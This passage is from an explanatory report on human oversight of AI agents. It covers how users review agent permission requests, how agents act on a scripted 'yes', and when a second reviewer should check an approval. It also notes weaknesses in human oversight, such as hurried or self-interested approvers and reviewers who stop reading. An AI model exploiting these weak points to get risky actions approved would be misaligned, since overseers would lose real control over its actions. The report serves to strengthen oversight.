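Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from the plain log was within the margin of error. People in real use would probably be less vigilant, since far fewer than half of the requests they review are unsafe. The better displays took about twice as long to read as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, while five would take less than three minutes. Detailed questions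 are therefore practical only if the agent asks few of them.

The user's answer also has to resolve the agent's doubt. Pochampally took 227 cases in which an agent working on a DelegationBench task had stopped to ask something, and replied each time with a fixed sentence telling it to go ahead. The agent then acted in 117 of the 120 cases where it had asked a simple permission question (97.5%). A plain "yes" worked less well for other questions:

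| Type of question | Agent acted after a plain "yes" |
|---|---|
| Simple permission | 97.5% |
| Permission mixed with a request for information | 75.0% |
| Choice between alternatives | 65.0% |
| Timing | 33.3% |

In most of the failures, the agent asked again or requested more information. This is sensible if it had asked whether to send a message now or tomorrow and received only a "yes". Agents should therefore ask for permission and for other details in separate questions. The replies were scripted, so the test shows that agents can use a clear answer, but not that the answer would be good.

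### When someone else should answer

A second person can sometimes judge a request better than the user. Koshy and colleagues built Venire to bring more people into decisions on Reddit, where a single moderator usually decides whether to remove a comment. Venire predicts how each moderator on the team would decide. It recommends a panel when it predicts that fewer than 70% of them would agree, or that at least 80% would disagree with a decision a moderator has just made. Panel members vote without seeing each other's votes, and the majority decides.

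In simulations, sending just over 30% of comments to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending every comment did. On a smaller dataset that used a real community's rule, reaching that level took about 60%. In both cases, the comments sent to the panel were chosen because the first decision differed from the predicted majority.

An agent could use the approval share in the same way after the user has answered. If the user approves something that only 10% of people would accept, the harness could hold the action and show it to a second person. Approvals that most people would also have given would not need this check, so the second person would see few cases.

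The second person may be a better judge, depending on the question. If an agent wants to cancel a database password, an engineer who runs the payment service knows more about the consequences than a user who only wants the nightly report fixed. Someone else may also be a better judge if the user gains from saying yes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent not benefit from the approval, which would exclude a developer rushing to finish a task. It also suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, a sign that the user may have stopped reading.

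A panel can't know whether the user wants to keep a holiday photo, and its votes should not overrule the user's answer on a choice that affects only the user. Panels are also slow. One moderator told Koshy and colleagues that a decision would no longer matter if it took three days, and an agent in the middle of a task can rarely wait even an hour. Asking a second person is most useful when an action is hard to undo, affects other people and can wait.
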